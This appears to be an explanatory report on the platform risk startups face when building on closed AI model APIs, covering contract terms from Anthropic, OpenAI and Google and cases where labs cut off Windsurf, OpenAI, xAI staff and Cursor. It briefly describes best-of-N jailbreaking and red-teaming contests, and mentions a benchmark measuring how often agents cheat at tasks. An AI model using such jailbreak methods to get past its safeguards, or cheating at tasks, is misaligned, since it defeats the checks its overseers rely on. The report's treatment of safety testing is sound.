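# API access revocation and platform risk for startups built on closed AI models

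## How startups depend on closed AI models

Many startups build their products on AI models that they pay to use over the internet. The models belong to labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google that train frontier models and sell access to them, and a lab can withdraw that access. In June 2025, according to Windsurf, a startup with an AI coding tool, Anthropic gave it less than a week of notice before cutting off nearly all the capacity it had been buying directly for three Claude models, although Windsurf was still willing to pay. Windsurf's account is now on the website of its later owner, Cognition, as *Statement on Anthropic Model Availability* (2025).

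This exposure is generally called platform risk, the risk that a supplier will change or withdraw a product that a business depends on. Makers of phone apps have faced it for years. It is less usual that some AI startups exist to find faults in their supplier's product. They test a lab's models for dangerous behavior, which requires the lab's permission, or at least its tolerance.

### What an API customer buys

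A model is closed when the lab that built it doesn't release its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Outsiders can use the model only through an API (application programming interface) offered by the lab or its resellers. The customer's software sends a request, usually some text and a few settings, and receives the model's answer. The lab bills by the amount of text sent and received, and identifies the account to charge by a secret string called an API key.

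*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes the model as a function f_θ, where θ stands for its parameters. The user chooses an input x and a temperature T, which controls how random the choice of words is, and receives the answer f_θ(x, T), but never sees θ. The lab can train the model further, compress it to save money or rewrite the hidden instructions that precede each prompt, and the user can only guess from the answers that something has changed. Claude users now have a little less control than this description implies, because Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists temperature and two related settings as removed from the API version of October 21, 2026, so requests containing them fail.

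A customer therefore has to use statistics to check whether it is getting the model it pays for. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, proposes a test for cases where a provider sends a fraction of requests to a cheaper model and bills for the advertised one. A simple comparison with known outputs will not catch this, because honest providers also differ in temperature, default instructions and other undocumented settings. An honest change of settings shifts the whole batch of answers, while partial substitution leaves individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to give, and the test uses this difference. The paper provides no evidence that the big labs substitute models this way, but a startup whose product suddenly gets worse has no direct way to find out why.

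The lab also sets prices, capacity, and how long each model version stays available. Anthropic, for example, gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, and requests to the model fail once it is retired.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts to its Mythos and Fable models, and their outputs, for 30 days on every platform that offers them, with an exception for some eligible organizations. Anthropic says in *Data retention practices for Covered Models* that it does this because some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations on a prompt in the hope that one will get past the model's safeguards. A company that tests safeguards does much the same thing in its ordinary work, so its traffic resembles the attacks Anthropic is looking for. When Anthropic's classifiers flag a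 chat as a violation of its usage policy, it keeps the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven.

### Building, fine-tuning and testing

Most startups that depend on a closed model build a product on it. Windsurf and its rival Cursor, for example, put models from several labs inside a code editor and add features that find relevant files, show proposed changes and connect to a company's other systems. How exposed such a business is depends on how much of its value comes from those features, which can vary between users. In its statement announcing the loss of Claude, Windsurf argued that a wrapper around a model is easy to build and that its own value lay in the product. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news* (2025) reported the opposing view, that these features don't help if the code is poor, and that code quality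 depends mainly on the model.

Fine-tuning ties a startup more closely to the lab. It means continuing a model's training on the customer's own examples, such as thousands of insurance claims with the correct decision attached, until the model does that one job well. With a closed model, the lab runs the training and keeps the resulting weights. The startup owns its examples and gets a model name to use in its API calls. OpenAI shuts down a fine-tuned model when it shuts down the base model, so fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 will stop working on January 14, 2027, when GPT-4.1 does. On January 6, OpenAI will stop accepting new fine-tuning jobs on its self-serve platform, even from active customers. The startup can take its examples to another supplier, but it has to do the training again.

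The remaining use is testing, in which startups study the model itself. Gray Swan, an AI security startup in Pittsburgh, runs new models through its own benchmarks and publishes the results for each model separately. By early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* held 78 model reports on 17 benchmarks. These measure, for example, how often a single attempt to extract help with chemical weapons succeeds, or how often an agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) cheats at an ordinary task.

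### What AI safety startups sell

AI safety startups can sell more than testing. BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups*, an essay urging people to found such companies, groups the possible products by where they are used: interpretability and evaluation tools for those who train models, red teaming and misuse monitoring for those who build applications on them, run-time guardrails for the enterprises that deploy them, and audits, certificates and insurance across all of these. The market is crowded. In October 2026, Prompt Security's *AI Security Startups Map* (2025), a directory that a vendor in the field curates and updates, listed 457 vendors. That figure includes many vendors of ordinary corporate security, such as identity management for AI agents, so the number focused mainly on the safety of the models themselves must be much smaller.

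An evaluation measures what a model can do or tends to do. Red teaming, or adversarial testing, deliberately tries to make it misbehave to find its faults. Gray Swan does both. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stress-test models before release and runs a public contest, the Arena, in which people compete for money to trick models into breaking their rules (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The Israeli firm Alice, formerly ActiveFence, red-teams models for Anthropic, Google and Cohere. It raised $140 million in August 2026 (Dina, 2026, *Schwartz*). Another testing company, Irregular, has reportedly worked for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Ofonagoro, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*).

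Guardrails are software that checks requests and answers and blocks the bad ones. Monitoring tools record what a deployed model or agent does so that people can notice problems. Realm Labs, profiled in *Realm Labs* (2026), works on both. Interpretability companies, of which Goodfire is the best known, study a model's internal workings to explain its behavior.

These businesses do not depend equally on the labs. A guardrail can sit in front of whichever model the client uses, so its maker loses little if one lab cuts it off, provided the client keeps its own access. But an interpretability company needs a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it runs, and an ordinary API does not provide them. It must use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, or make a special arrangement with a lab.

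### The routes to a model

A startup can buy access to a closed model directly from the lab. This first-party access is the simplest route, and it is the kind Windsurf lost. The big cloud companies also resell closed models. Amazon does so through Bedrock, Google through the service long known as Vertex AI, and Microsoft through Foundry on its Azure cloud.

Using a closed model through a cloud provider may make a startup somewhat less dependent on the lab. Amazon runs Bedrock, and Google runs one of the two versions of Claude on its cloud; each sets its own retirement dates for Claude models. Anthropic runs Claude Platform on AWS, Claude on Microsoft Foundry, and the other version on Google's cloud. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, whoever runs the service also processes the customer's data. Two Claude services bought through Amazon can therefore differ in who runs the model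 and who holds the logs. Some of Anthropic's rules apply even when a cloud provider runs the service. For example, the 30-day retention of prompts also applies on Bedrock, and only the place of storage changes. Capacity can also be limited. In June 2025, Windsurf had some Claude capacity from other providers, but too little to meet demand at such short notice.

A startup can also ask its users to bring their own API keys. Each user opens an account with the lab, pays the lab and enters the key in the startup's product. Windsurf fell back on this for its free users. Cursor's customers can do the same for OpenAI's models, which OpenAI decided in 2026 to withdraw from Cursor's menu. The market research firm IDC noted in *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) that Cursor then no longer handles the choice of model, the billing or the routing of requests. The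 lab gains a contract with every user and can more easily trace who does what with the outputs.

A startup can download an open-weight model and run it on its own or rented machines, and no lab can switch off that copy. This gives a company that builds a product an alternative to closed models wherever the open model is good enough. It doesn't help a company that tests Claude or GPT, because the company needs access to those specific models.

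### Why a tester cannot switch

When Windsurf lost most of its Claude capacity, it directed users to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and cut its rate for that model by a quarter. The discount suggests that Windsurf did not expect every user to be happy with the switch, and changing models also takes engineering work. Still, the users wanted working code, which more than one model can write.

If Gray Swan lost access to GPT-6.2 Astra, testing another model could not replace the missing report. In Gray Swan's results, a single attempt to extract help with chemical weapons succeeds 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Results differ even between models from the same lab and generation. On the benchmark for cheating agents, Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Open-weight models may be even worse substitutes. Gray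 Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that in the first Arena contest, in 2024, contestants often broke open models from Chinese labs within minutes but needed many hours of attempts to break models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Judging the closed models by the open ones would have made their safeguards seem much weaker than they were.

A study that compares an old version of a model with a new one needs access to both, and Anthropic concedes that when it retires models, researchers lose some they need for ongoing work.

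The asymmetry holds only for claims about a particular closed model. A startup that sells red-teaming software for clients to run on their own applications can rely on the clients' access, and a researcher who wants to know whether an attack method works at all can often develop it on an open-weight model. But buyers of safety tests and the public mostly want to know about the models people use, and many of those are closed.

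API access also gives testers only part of what they want. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes black-box access, where the evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs, from grey-box access, which adds some internal states and the ability to fine-tune. Black-box testing cannot efficiently cover all possible inputs, so its results depend heavily on how skillfully the evaluator prompts the model. By this classification, OpenAI's closure of self-serve fine-tuning takes a grey-box method away from ordinary customers. The gap between black-box and grey-box access may matter more as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that Anthropic's interpretability team expects outputs and written reasoning to reveal less in future, because models do more of their thinking without putting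 it into words. Outside access of any depth still depends on the developer's discretion, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes, and is often limited to the API.

The lab that exercises this discretion may be the startup's supplier, customer and competitor at once, because it sells models, pays outsiders to test them, and sells its own tools and applications. Windsurf bought access to Claude from Anthropic, whose Claude Code is a rival coding tool. Gray Swan publishes results on the models of labs that also hire it, and Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI funded the $300,000 in prizes for its autumn 2026 contest. Labs also invest in startups and try to acquire them. Anthropic has backed Goodfire, and OpenAI explored buying it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI 'Thinks'*. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026)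 announced that it would acquire Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming and evaluation software, and build automated red teaming into its own platform for AI agents. It later set November 30, 2026 as the shutdown date for its hosted evaluation tool and told users to move to Promptfoo. An independent startup that sells evaluation software to OpenAI's customers now competes with the product OpenAI recommends to them, and it may need OpenAI's API to run its tests.

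## What the contracts let a lab do

A startup that opens an API account accepts the lab's standard business terms, often by clicking a button. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* bind a customer no later than its first use of the API. Under terms like these, a lab can terminate the contract, usually after a notice period, or suspend access while the contract stays in force, often without notice. The startup's product stops working either way, so the main difference for its users is how soon that happens.

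In *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, Muir, Burnat and Joinson (2026) compared the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI as of November 2025. They found substantial differences in how strict and specific the restrictions were, and particular complications for security researchers.

The terms also change. OpenAI's contract with its API customers is the Services Agreement. *New OpenAI Services Agreement* (2025), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, announced a version that took effect on May 31, 2025. According to ConductAtlas (2026), which archives such documents, OpenAI replaced that version on January 1, 2026, and the January version was still in place on October 21. The 2025 wording nevertheless seems a good guide to the current one, because it matches the passages that ConductAtlas quotes from the newer version and the use restrictions in a version that the US government's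 purchasing agency approved on April 30, 2026.

### Termination and suspension

Under clause I.2 of Anthropic's terms, either side can end the contract at any time without giving a reason, but Anthropic must give 30 days' notice. If the customer has seriously breached the contract, Anthropic must also give 30 days' notice, and the customer can use that time to fix the breach. This chance to fix the breach protects the customer very little, because Anthropic can still end the contract without giving a reason. Anthropic can terminate immediately only if it reasonably believes that the law forbids it to supply the customer.

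Suspension under clause I.3 is much quicker. Anthropic may stop access to some or all of its services if it "reasonably believes or determines" that there is a risk to or attack on those services, or that the customer has broken the law, the usage policy or the ban on competing uses. It may also suspend access if supplying the customer would materially increase its costs, or if one of its own vendors cuts it off. The drafters may have had the cost of new regulation in mind, since the ground about cost is next to one about legal prohibitions, but the wording has no such limit. Anthropic promises only reasonable efforts to notify the customer, and may do so after access has stopped. The clause sets no maximum length for a suspension.

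OpenAI's 2025 contract gives customers more protection against termination. Clause 11.2 lets OpenAI end the contract if the customer leaves a material breach uncorrected for 30 days, goes out of business or becomes insolvent, but there is no general right to end it early without a reason. OpenAI can still decline to renew when the agreed period runs out, and it can change the service during that period. If a change materially reduces what the service does, the customer's remedy under clause 2.3 is to leave. The customer has five business days to decide and must then give 30 days' notice. This right does not help a startup that depended on the missing function.

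Clause 8.2 lets OpenAI limit or suspend access when the law requires it, when the customer violates the contract or OpenAI's policies, or when this is necessary to deal with a "Security Emergency", which includes any use that could reasonably create a security risk, a credible risk of harm, or liability for OpenAI. The clause is stricter on policy violations than OpenAI's *Business Terms* of November 2023, which required "repeated or material violations" and committed OpenAI to try to let the customer resolve the problem before it acted. Since 2025, any violation has been enough, and OpenAI promises to cooperate on restoring access afterwards. However, the 2023 terms let OpenAI terminate on the same grounds as it could suspend, and the 2025 text does not.

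A buyer with more bargaining power gets better terms. In its contract for US government customers, OpenAI removed contract violations from the grounds in clause 8.2, and an addendum subjects any suspension for a violation to the federal procedure for contract disputes. OpenAI must keep performing the contract while such a dispute is pending, and it can't materially reduce the service without the government's consent. A startup that accepts the terms online doesn't get these protections.

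Google's customers have the weakest contractual position. The Gemini API has its own terms, but it also falls under the general terms for Google's APIs, which Google (2021) last modified before it offered a Gemini model. Under the general terms, Google can end the contract or withdraw access "for any reason and at any time", with no notice period and no liability. It can also suspend a customer without notice if it reasonably believes that the customer is violating the terms.

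xAI's position is similar. Its enterprise terms of August 14, 2026, as ConductAtlas quotes them, let it monitor accounts for violations and respond at its "sole discretion", up to "immediate account termination". The current edition, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service*, is in the name of SpaceXSI. When a lab can terminate a contract on the spot, it hardly needs a separate power to suspend.

### When a whole organization loses access

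In 2026 the Argentine firm Belo lost all its Claude accounts. Clause I.3 of Anthropic's standard terms allows a suspension this broad. It applies when "Customer or any User" violates the rules, and "User" includes both a firm's own staff and the customers of a product built on the API. One person's conduct can therefore be grounds for suspending everyone, and Anthropic does not have to try blocking that person first.

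This matters most to startups that can't vet their users, and to those whose users misbehave on purpose. For example, a company that runs contests in which the public tries to break models will send many requests that violate the usage policy unless the lab has agreed to them.

OpenAI's 2025 text has an intermediate step in clause 8.1, under which OpenAI may ask the customer to suspend an offending user and may suspend the user itself if the customer doesn't act promptly. But the customer is responsible for what its users do, so OpenAI can also treat the incident as the customer's own violation and go straight to clause 8.2.

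Anthropic's commercial terms contain no appeal procedure, so any appeal it offers a suspended business is a matter of policy rather than a contractual right. The contract's dispute process is slow. The customer sends a notice of dispute, the two sides negotiate for up to 45 days, and only then can either go to a single arbitrator, in Dublin for European customers and in San Francisco for the rest. Anthropic could give 30 days' notice of termination on the first day of negotiations, and the contract would end before arbitration began.

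A customer could instead ask a court for an injunction, an order to restore access while the dispute continues. Anthropic's terms leave this open, as do Google's, which send disputes to the courts of Santa Clara County, California. OpenAI's 2025 terms require a 60-day negotiation period and then arbitration, except for injunctions to stop "unauthorized use or abuse of the Services" or infringement of intellectual property. A suspended customer would rarely have either complaint against OpenAI. None of these terms settle whether a judge would order a lab to reconnect a startup.

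Complaining in public may be risky too. Clause 10 of OpenAI's agreement forbids either side from making "any public statement about its relationship with the other Party" without written permission. Read literally, it prevents a suspended startup from announcing the suspension, because the contract is still in force, but it does not bind a startup whose contract has ended, because it is not listed among the clauses that survive termination. The 2026 government version has the same clause. Anthropic's terms have no equivalent.

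### What a customer can recover

Suppose a startup pays Anthropic $20,000 a month and earns $100,000 a month from a product built on Claude. Anthropic suspends the startup for two months, and the startup loses all $200,000 of that revenue. If Anthropic had one of the grounds in clause I.3, it owes the startup nothing, because the clause excludes all liability for the consequences of the suspension. Most of these grounds require only a reasonable belief, so the exclusion can apply even if Anthropic was mistaken.

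Even if Anthropic had no such ground, clause L.3 caps its liability at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which would be $240,000 here. The clause also excludes lost revenue, lost profits and the cost of buying a substitute, which are nearly everything a suspended startup loses. The startup might recover fees for a service it didn't receive. For beta services, Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* lower the cap to $1,000 or the year's fees, whichever is less.

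Google caps its liability at six months' fees, or $120,000 in this example, and may choose to supply the API again instead of paying. It too excludes lost revenue and profits.

OpenAI's 2025 text has the same 12-month cap as Anthropic's and also excludes lost profits, but neither limit applies to gross negligence or willful misconduct. A startup that could prove OpenAI had cut it off in bad faith might therefore claim its real losses. The exclusion of lost profits also doesn't apply when a customer breaches the use restrictions in clause 3.3, which include the ban on training competing models. OpenAI could then claim its own lost profits from the startup, at least up to the cap, while the startup couldn't claim profits it lost through an ordinary mistake by OpenAI.

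Losing access can create new debts. If an OpenAI customer has committed to a minimum spend, the unpaid remainder falls due when the contract ends, unless the customer ended it over a breach by OpenAI. OpenAI's *Service credit terms* also let the company suspend or terminate a customer's prepaid balance along with the customer's access.

### Competing models and competing products

A competing-use clause forbids customers from using a model or its outputs to build something that competes with the lab. Labs have reason to want one because a rival can collect a model's answers in bulk and train a cheaper model to imitate them, without paying for the research behind the original. The clauses vary widely in how much they prohibit beyond this kind of copying.

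Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2026) forbid customers from using its services to develop models that compete with those services, such as the Gemini API and Google AI Studio. Google's general API terms also forbid offering third parties something that works substantially like the API itself. Neither restriction covers a code editor or a legal research tool, but the general terms warn customers that Google may launch products that compete with theirs.

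OpenAI's clause 3.3(e) prohibits using outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's "products and services". The clause covers only models, but it applies to a model that competes with anything OpenAI sells.

Clause D.4 of Anthropic's terms bans access for the purpose of building "a competing product or service, including to train competing AI models". The ban covers competing products other than models, because under clause M.6 "including" does not limit what comes before it. It also applies to access itself, whatever happens to the outputs, so a company that had Claude write the code for a competing product would arguably breach it even if the finished product never sent a request to Claude.

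Anthropic's terms don't define "competing". Read literally, the clause would cover coding tools such as Cursor and Windsurf, since Anthropic sells Claude Code. Yet clause A.1 permits customers to use Claude in products for their own customers, and Anthropic has supplied the makers of both tools. A sensible reading has to allow some overlap, but the terms don't specify how much. A startup can't rely on past tolerance, because under clause M.3 a delay in enforcing a right does not waive it. Courts often read an unclear term against the party that wrote it, but clause M.6 is meant to prevent this by stating that neither party counts as the drafter.

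A ban on competing models applies to companies that train models, and most startups train none or only small ones for narrow jobs. A ban on competing products can apply to any startup that sells something the lab also sells, and the number of such startups grows whenever the lab enters a new market. For example, OpenAI moved into red-teaming software with Promptfoo. If its contract had used Anthropic's wording, every independent seller of such software that used GPT would have faced a possible breach of contract without changing its own product. Under OpenAI's actual wording, only sellers that trained models on OpenAI's outputs faced that risk.

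A startup whose product now competes with the lab's could argue that it didn't compete when it was built. That argument might protect a finished product, but software companies regularly change their products, and adding a feature arguably counts as further building.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI (2025 text) | Google (Gemini API) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a customer may not build | Competing products or services, including competing models | Competing models developed with outputs, with exceptions for in-house classifiers and for fine-tuning OpenAI's own models | Models that compete with its services; a close copy of the API |
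| Notice of termination | 30 days, no reason needed | 30 days to correct a material breach; no general right to end the contract early without a reason | None, no reason needed |
| Main grounds for suspension | Reasonable belief in a violation, a security risk or a material rise in cost; loss of a vendor | Legal requirement, any violation, or a "Security Emergency" | Reasonable belief in a violation |
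| Notice of suspension | Reasonable efforts, possibly afterwards | Reasonable efforts, but none if necessary | None |
| Most a customer can recover | 12 months' fees, excluding lost revenue; nothing for a suspension on the listed grounds | 12 months' fees, excluding lost profits; neither limit covers willful misconduct | Six months' fees, excluding lost revenue |
| Notice of changes to the terms | 30 days | 30 days if OpenAI considers the change material | 30 days |

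The last row means none of these rules is fixed for long. A product that is clearly allowed today may be forbidden in a month, and the customer's only choice is to accept the change or leave. The one useful exception in OpenAI's 2025 text is clause 16.13, under which most updates don't apply to an order form that both sides signed before OpenAI gave notice of them. An order placed on an automated web page doesn't count. A startup that can get a signed order form can keep the rules it agreed to, at least for the services the form covers.

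### Three products under the clauses

Consider a startup that sells a guardrail classifier, an automated red-teaming tool and an evaluation dashboard, all of which use GPT, Claude and Gemini.

The startup trained the classifier, a small model that labels requests as safe or dangerous, on answers from larger models. The first question under OpenAI's clause 3.3(e) is whether the classifier competes with something OpenAI offers. It probably does, because OpenAI has its own moderation tool, which an addendum to its government contract names as one way for customers to screen content.

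The startup then needs what the contract calls a "Permitted Exception", which has two parts. A customer may use outputs to develop models "primarily intended to categorize, classify, or organize data", but only if they "are not distributed or made commercially available to third parties". It may also fine-tune or customize models that OpenAI provides for the purpose. The startup's classifier fits the first part's description, but it is excluded because the startup sells it. A bank could train the same classifier for its own chatbot. A safety group that published the weights for free would have the same problem as the startup, because the exception also excludes models that the customer distributes.

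OpenAI has kept this condition since at least November 2023, and it was still in the government version of April 2026. The startup could work around it in several ways, though they change the business. It could sell software that lets each client train a classifier on the client's own outputs and keep it in-house. It could fine-tune one of OpenAI's models to do the classifying, but OpenAI will stop taking new self-serve fine-tuning jobs in January 2027. Or it could train the classifier on text written by people or by open-weight models, if their licenses allow this.

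Whether Anthropic's terms prohibit the classifier depends on the word "competing", which they don't define. A broad reading would cover the classifier because a client could pay Anthropic to have Claude label the same requests. Under a narrower reading, the answer would depend on whether Anthropic sells a guardrail as a separate product. Anthropic exempts fine-tuning from its ban on training only when the customer uses Anthropic's own fine-tuning service. Google's clause is less of a threat because a classifier that can only label requests isn't much of a competitor to the Gemini API, even though the API has built-in safety filters.

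The red-teaming tool is ordinary software that sends a model thousands of hostile prompts and records which ones work. It isn't a model, so the bans on competing models don't apply to it. But it is designed to get past a model's safeguards. Clause 3.3(h) of OpenAI's agreement forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", and Google forbids even attempting to. Without the lab's permission, the startup may be violating its contract with OpenAI or Google every time it demonstrates the product on one of their models, and a violation is grounds for suspension. Anthropic's commercial terms have no such clause themselves and leave the matter to the usage policy they incorporate.

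Two features that would improve the tool would also weaken the startup's position under the contract. The first is an attacker model trained on GPT's outputs. This model would generate text rather than classify it, so the exception for classifiers wouldn't cover it, even for internal use. The startup could train it only if the model didn't compete with OpenAI's products. The second is a hosted version of the tool that asks each client for an API key. Clause 3.3(g) forbids customers to "buy, sell, or transfer API keys from, to, or with a third party". The clause is probably aimed at a trade in keys, since OpenAI's customers do enter their keys in products such as Cursor, but its wording is broad enough to cover this arrangement.

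The evaluation dashboard fits most easily within OpenAI's and Google's terms. It sends models a fixed set of test questions, scores the answers and charts the results, none of which involves developing a model. That would change if the startup trained its own model to do the scoring, because that model would be another classifier sold to clients. When Gemini bases its answers on Google Search, Google's terms also say that customers may not "analyze, train on, or otherwise learn from" those answers. A dashboard that measured how often they were true would seem to break this rule, although many clients would want that measurement. The dashboard complies with Anthropic's clause as long as it doesn't compete with an Anthropic product, but the startup can't control what Anthropic decides to sell.

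## Cutoffs of rivals and of customers that rivals buy

Between June 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic cut off or restricted Windsurf, OpenAI and xAI, and in August 2026 OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor. OpenAI and xAI are frontier labs. Windsurf and Cursor made coding tools, and each had been bought by a frontier lab or, according to the press, was about to be.

### Anthropic and Windsurf, June 2025

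OpenAI reportedly bid $3 billion for Windsurf in April 2025 (SiliconANGLE, *AI coding assistant startup Cognition acquires rival Windsurf*, 2025). When Anthropic launched Claude 4 the following month, it gave first-day direct access to Cursor, Microsoft's GitHub Copilot and Cognition's coding agent Devin, but not to Windsurf. Windsurf's users could reach the new models only with their own API keys, which developers found more expensive and complicated (Techzine, *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic (update)*, 2025).

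On June 3, Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, announced on X that Anthropic was also cutting nearly all of Windsurf's first-party access to three older models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the version of 3.7 that reasons before it answers. He said Anthropic had given less than five days' notice, according to *Anthropic Abruptly Terminates Windsurf's Access to Claude Models* (Blumberg, 2025). Windsurf removed the three models from its free tier and trials, except for users with their own API keys, and warned other users of possible shortages.

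Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, confirmed that same week that the reported sale was the main reason for the cutoff. He said it "would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI", The Decoder reported. He also said that computing capacity was limited, although new infrastructure from Amazon was coming, and that Anthropic preferred customers who would keep working with it. Windsurf complained that Anthropic's conduct would harm many companies in the industry.

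A shortage of computing capacity can force a lab to turn away paying customers, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic singled out Windsurf. Cursor, Devin and Copilot needed the same capacity and also competed with Claude Code. Anthropic also let Windsurf users keep using Claude with their own API keys. Those requests use the same models, although the higher price probably reduced demand.

OpenAI never completed its purchase of Windsurf, although Techzine and Blumberg both wrote as if it already had. In July, Google paid $2.3 billion to license Windsurf's technology and hired Mohan, his co-founder Douglas Chen and several researchers. Cognition announced on July 14 that it would buy what remained. Windsurf's Jeff Wang said in the announcement video that "we're friends with Anthropic again", according to VentureBeat. By July 16, about six weeks after the cutoff, Windsurf's paying users had first-party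 access to Claude Sonnet 4, one of the Claude 4 models, according to an update that Cognition added to Windsurf's statement. TechTalks' *Windsurf navigates AI’s model-application war with Devin, renewed Anthropic pact* (2025) called this a significant reversal.

It is hard to tell how much the cutoff hurt Windsurf's business. Techzine put its annual revenue at $100 million in April, while Cognition gave its annual recurring revenue as $82 million in July, according to The American Bazaar (2025). The two figures may not measure the same thing, and in the meantime Windsurf also lost its chief executive and a $3 billion sale. Cognition said recurring revenue from large companies was doubling every quarter.

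Anthropic's standard terms promise 30 days' notice of termination, but Windsurf got less than a week's notice. Windsurf's contract is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic broke it. A customer of that size may well have had a custom contract with a shorter notice period or a fixed term. Anthropic may also not have terminated the contract at all. Windsurf wrote that it was losing capacity, and a lab can cut the traffic it accepts while a contract stays in force.

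Suspension is the other quick way to cut off access under the standard terms, but clause I.3 does not list a reported takeover or a shortage of computing capacity as grounds for it. The clause does cover competing use, but Anthropic's spokesperson, Steve Mnich, pointed out that people could still use Claude 4 in Windsurf with an API key. He probably would not have said that if Anthropic had regarded Windsurf's product itself as a breach.

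### Anthropic and OpenAI, July 2025

Anthropic was already selling Claude to OpenAI through an API account when Kaplan called such sales odd. It revoked OpenAI's access on July 29, 2025, according to a WIRED report three days later. WIRED mentioned no notice period.

Anthropic said it revoked OpenAI's access because OpenAI had breached the competing-use clause. Its spokesperson, Christopher Nulty, said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before GPT-5 launched. WIRED's sources described a different use, in which OpenAI connected Claude to its internal tools through the API to compare it with its own models at coding and writing, and to see how Claude responded to dangerous prompts, such as those about self-harm.

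OpenAI's chief communications officer, Hannah Wong, replied that evaluating other companies' systems was industry standard. She called the decision disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Her reply did not address Nulty's objection to a rival's engineers writing code with Claude. Anthropic was willing to allow evaluation, and Nulty said that OpenAI would keep API access for benchmarking and safety evaluation. The two labs had tested each other's models for safety that summer, and they published the joint evaluation at the end of August.

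Benchmarking is hard to separate from building a competing product, because a benchmark shows a lab where its model is behind, and the lab can then train the model to catch up. Read literally, Anthropic's ban on using Claude to build a competing product would cover much of this benchmarking, so OpenAI's remaining access depended more on Anthropic's goodwill than on the clause's wording. A startup whose business is comparing models also depends on that goodwill, but it can't offer Anthropic access to a frontier model in return.

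OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, nine days after losing access to Claude. The cutoff is very unlikely to have delayed that model, but it may have slowed later work by engineers who preferred Claude.

### xAI's staff inside Cursor, January 2026

Engineers at Elon Musk's lab xAI used Claude through Cursor until January 2026, when it stopped responding to them. In a memo that soon reached the press, xAI co-founder Tony Wu told staff that, according to Cursor, Anthropic was enforcing a new policy against all its major competitors. This account of Anthropic's reasons is second-hand. The staff apparently had no warning, since Wu assumed that many of them had already discovered the problem. They could still use the other models in Cursor.

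Cursor kept its access. Anthropic's standard terms allow it to suspend a customer entirely, but it acted, or had Cursor act, against only one group of users. A lab can therefore also block a rival from using its models through other companies' products. A startup such as Cursor may then have the awkward job of enforcing its supplier's policy against its own paying customers.

Wu expected the loss to make xAI less productive for a while, but he thought it would also push the company to develop its own coding models and products. Roughly that happened, though there is no evidence that the cutoff caused it. SpaceX absorbed xAI in February. In June, SpaceX agreed to buy Anysphere, which makes Cursor, for $60 billion in stock, and said it had been training a model jointly with Cursor for several months, according to Fortune (2026).

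### OpenAI and Cursor, August to December 2026

SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on August 14, 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it would wind down its contract with Cursor, and proposed November 12 as the shutoff date.

OpenAI's custom contract with Cursor included a change-of-control clause, which lets a supplier cancel when its customer gets a new owner. OpenAI had only a limited time to use the clause, and it said it was giving the longest notice the contract allowed. November 12 was 76 days after the notice and exactly 90 days after the purchase closed, so the contract may have allowed OpenAI 90 days from the change of owner. OpenAI kept its existing models in Cursor during the notice period but withheld future ones, including Astra, which it was about to release.

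OpenAI's stated reason was distrust of the new owner. It wrote that Twitter, now part of SpaceX, had broken a contract with it after Musk bought the company, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI violated OpenAI's terms of service. The admission concerned distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. The Twitter dispute also seems to have been about a cutoff, because Musk announced in December 2022 that he was pausing OpenAI's access to Twitter's data. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of anything and praised the Cursor team, with which it had worked for nearly four years.

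Musk responded that he "couldn't care less", Shah and Kalia reported in *OpenAI to cut off AI models for SpaceX-owned Cursor*. Michael Truell, a co-founder of Cursor and now an executive at SpaceX, said that his company was talking to OpenAI to resolve the issue. He also said that Cursor had trusted OpenAI's platform to be neutral infrastructure, and that OpenAI's models accounted for only about 5% of its user traffic. Many people on social media doubted that figure. Truell had a reason to make the loss look small, and the models' share of revenue can differ from their share of traffic.

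Cursor also had a strong substitute in Grok 4.5, which it had developed with SpaceX and offered on every plan since July. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) argued that losing OpenAI would therefore hurt Cursor less than it would have in June. Developers could have kept using OpenAI's models in the editor by entering their own API keys and paying OpenAI's standard prices. Within hours of the announcement, Tom Brown, one of Anthropic's founders, promised to keep increasing the computing capacity for Claude in Cursor.

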